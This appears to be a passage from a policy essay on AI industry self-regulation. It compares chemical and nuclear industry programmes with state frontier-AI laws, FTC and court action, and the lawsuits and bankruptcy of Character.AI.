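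Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a more negative conclusion in a later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Heavily polluting companies had the most to gain from the programme's reputation and could benefit from it without polluting less. The association began to require outside certification in the 2000s, after the period that King and Lenox studied.

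The nuclear industry built a much stricter system. Within a year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the utilities that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team of experienced engineers to each plant for a couple of weeks and grades what they find. The chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting. A poor grade can also raise a utility's insurance premiums. INPO has the backing of a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut down a reactor.

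In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees described how these pressures worked together. INPO had repeatedly warned Philadelphia Electric about poor management at its Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a damning assessment of its leadership, and its top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the regulator had acted.

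Safety improved, with unplanned automatic shutdowns falling from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. Nobody can say how much of this was due to INPO, because the regulator was tightening its rules at the same time and every utility had joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison.

AI companies resemble nuclear utilities in that a disaster at one could bring public anger and strict laws on all of them. But most American utilities were regional monopolies in 1979. They could share their mistakes without helping a competitor, and customers paid for safety improvements through regulated prices. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, so they have more to lose from opening their records to one another. The Accord is currently closer to Responsible Care with an auditor than to INPO, because it has no common grades, no link to insurance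 and no regulator that can close a laboratory.

### From company practice to state law

American states have begun to introduce penalties, mostly by writing existing company practices into law. Illinois passed a similar law after California and New York did.

| Law | Taken from company practice | Added by the law | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks and system cards | A duty to follow the framework, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Since 1 January 2026 |
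| New York's RAISE Act | The same documents | Incident reports within 72 hours, an oversight office that can make further rules | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same documents | Yearly independent audits | Some duties from 1 January 2027, audits and most others from 2028 |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Voluntary outside assessments | Official credentials, a register and independence rules for auditors | SB 813 from 1 January 2027; compulsory registration from 2029 |

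Therefore, only SB 53 was in force in early December 2026. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice" but that their reporting was not consistent enough. A developer can satisfy the law's reporting duty with its usual system card.

The most important addition requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a developer skips a test it promised to run, California's attorney general can take it to court. A developer must also publish its reasons within 30 days of materially changing its framework, and it may not make materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. It must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

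These duties have gaps. Each company still writes its own framework, so it can avoid breaking a strict rule by leaving it out. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but the definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not count. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has since asked experts whether to extend reporting to cases where a developer loses control of a model.

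The penalties are small too. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which OpenAI takes in as revenue about every ten and a half minutes. If the state has a 50% chance of catching a violation, a single fine of that size deters only violations that save the company less than $500,000. An earlier version of the bill set the limit at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

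New York made a similar retreat. Its legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban, took most of its language from SB 53, and cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law is still useful because, as Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, a new office in the state's financial regulator can require further reports without another statute.

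California's two laws of September 2026 regulate auditors but don't require any developer to have an audit. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would bias them. Nobody who had major responsibility for the matter at the audited company in the previous year may take part. SB 813 also lets a developer sued over harm from its model present its audit as relevant evidence, though not conclusive proof, that it was careful. This gives companies a reason to pay for a voluntary audit.

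Illinois goes further by making audits compulsory. Companies will have to publish a redacted report each year and give the full one to the state (National Law Review, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026). TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The objection has some force while there are few agreed standards, and the Accord's regular meetings could help companies agree on more.

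Statutes may not last either. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). If Congress passes a weaker law that overrides state laws, companies will be left with their voluntary practices again. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require risk management and independent evaluation nationwide, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

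### What the threat of a law can do

Companies often change their conduct before a law requires it. On the day in May 2026 when the Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit the laws of all three states, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The Illinois audit was still more than a year and a half away. Moving early makes sense if the law is likely to come anyway, because the company can build its procedures gradually and show legislators an example that suits it.

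A company may also regulate itself to prevent a law from being passed. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, 2000) explains how this can work. Suppose a law would give the public protection worth $80 million, but campaigners would have to spend $30 million to get it passed. If companies voluntarily provide protection worth a little over $50 million, the campaign is no longer worth running. After accounting for the cost of campaigning, the public does about as well as it would have under the law, and the companies avoid the stricter standard.

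The three economists found some support for this in data on toxic chemicals. Emissions fell faster in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups, and companies there presumably had more reason to fear new rules.

A voluntary practice adopted to avoid regulation lasts only as long as the threat of regulation does. If companies drop the practice once legislators lose interest, the public ends up with neither the practice nor a law. Something like this happened after 2023. Joe Biden's White House presented that year's voluntary AI commitments as a step towards regulation and promised to pursue legislation with both parties, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies*. Biden also issued an executive order, which Trump later rescinded. More than three years after the first companies signed the commitments, Congress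 still hadn't passed a general law on frontier AI.

The Accord could have the same effect. Eastland describes it as an attempt to sidestep new government rules at a time when more than seven in ten voters told pollsters they preferred candidates who backed stricter rules. The text leaves room for later laws, but on the day he signed the Accord, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI's development. The companies therefore had little reason to fear that breaking a commitment would lead to a federal law. They had more reason to fear state legislatures and angry voters.

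Voluntary codes can also favour the companies that write them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when the White House invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to discuss oversight of frontier models in August 2026, smaller laboratories were unhappy about rules that Washington was keeping private. They had reason to worry, because an audit that costs $5 million a year is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 5% for one that earns $100 million. If customers come to expect the audit, the large company gains an advantage even if its models are no safer.

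The state laws deal with this better than the Accord does, because they reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. But a small company could also train a dangerous model. The laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks, so they could miss a developer that reaches the same abilities with less computing. A minimum standard imposed on the wrong company can also make products less safe, as in the model by Laufer and colleagues.

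### Agencies and courts

In September 2025 the FTC used its existing powers to order seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character.AI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots and protected children who used them. Such an order requires a company to answer but doesn't accuse it of anything. By October 2026 the law firm Crowell & Moring had listed the FTC among several authorities investigating alleged harms from AI with "increasing aggressiveness".

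The Accord might give the FTC something to enforce. Its signatories publicly committed to controls and audits, and they linked those steps to building "trust with customers and the public" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). A company that later told customers it had an independent audit when it didn't could face a charge of deception. Vaguer promises, such as "robust" controls, would be harder to bring a case over. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who is also a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the December deadlines, would have to decide whether to prosecute companies for breaking an agreement that his own administration celebrates.

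States can act on their own. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The case has only begun. If the state wins, developers will have a financial reason to prevent harm to people and companies that never bought their products. Subscriptions and reputation give them only a weak one. A lawsuit still comes after the harm, and this one also came after a company had admitted what happened.

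### Character.AI

Character.AI let people talk to fictional characters, and teenagers were among its most devoted users. Its history is the clearest test so far of whether customers or courts make a chatbot company change.

| Date | Pressure from outside | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer | Announced new safety measures, including changes for minors |
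| December 2024 | Two Texas families sued | Announced a separate model for teenagers and parental controls |
| May 2025 | A federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's case proceed | Continued to fight the case |
| September 2025 | The FTC demanded information, and more families sued | Continued to offer open-ended chat to minors |
| October 2025 | California regulated companion chatbots, and senators proposed banning them for minors | Announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November |
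| January 2026 | Several families' cases were still pending | Agreed with Google, a co-defendant, to settle them |
| October 2026 | | Announced its bankruptcy |

Character.AI announced its first two sets of changes within days of a lawsuit each time. Its ban on open-ended chat came about two weeks after Newsom signed California's law and one day after the proposal in the Senate. *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) announced the signing on 13 October. The company attributed the ban to news reports and questions from regulators.

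Customers put much less pressure on Character.AI. It still had about 20 million monthly users in the autumn of 2025, a year after Garcia's lawsuit had made news around the world. Many of its teenage users were attached to the product and upset about the ban, and their parents often didn't know what they were doing with it. Garcia could no longer protect her son by cancelling an account, but she could still sue the company.

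Courts, lawmakers and the press therefore together brought about most of the change. The families settled before any jury decided whether the product was defective, but their lawsuits had already put private conversations on the public record and made it expensive to carry on as before. The Florida judge added to that expense when she declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. Legislators then had evidence for a general rule. California has since added a requirement for independent child-safety audits of chatbot operators, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

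The cause of the bankruptcy is less certain. The lawsuits were expensive, and the ban drove away some of the company's keenest users, although it had said minors were less than a tenth of the total. But Google had also hired away its founders in 2024, and much larger competitors offered similar chatbots. In early December 2026 a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, about 3% of the $1 billion at which investors had once valued the company. Forty-two attorneys general had opposed a sale of users' chats. When Character.AI announced the auction result, it said the service would continue and user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

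A company can't pay more than it owns, so lawsuits give it no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper of that name. A company worth $32 million would lose no more from an accident that does $3 billion of damage than from one that does $32 million. Google's presence as a co-defendant eased the problem for the families, but people harmed by a small developer's dangerous model may have no rich co-defendant to sue. When the harm could far exceed what a developer owns, requiring it to pass an audit before release protects people better than letting victims seek compensation afterwards.
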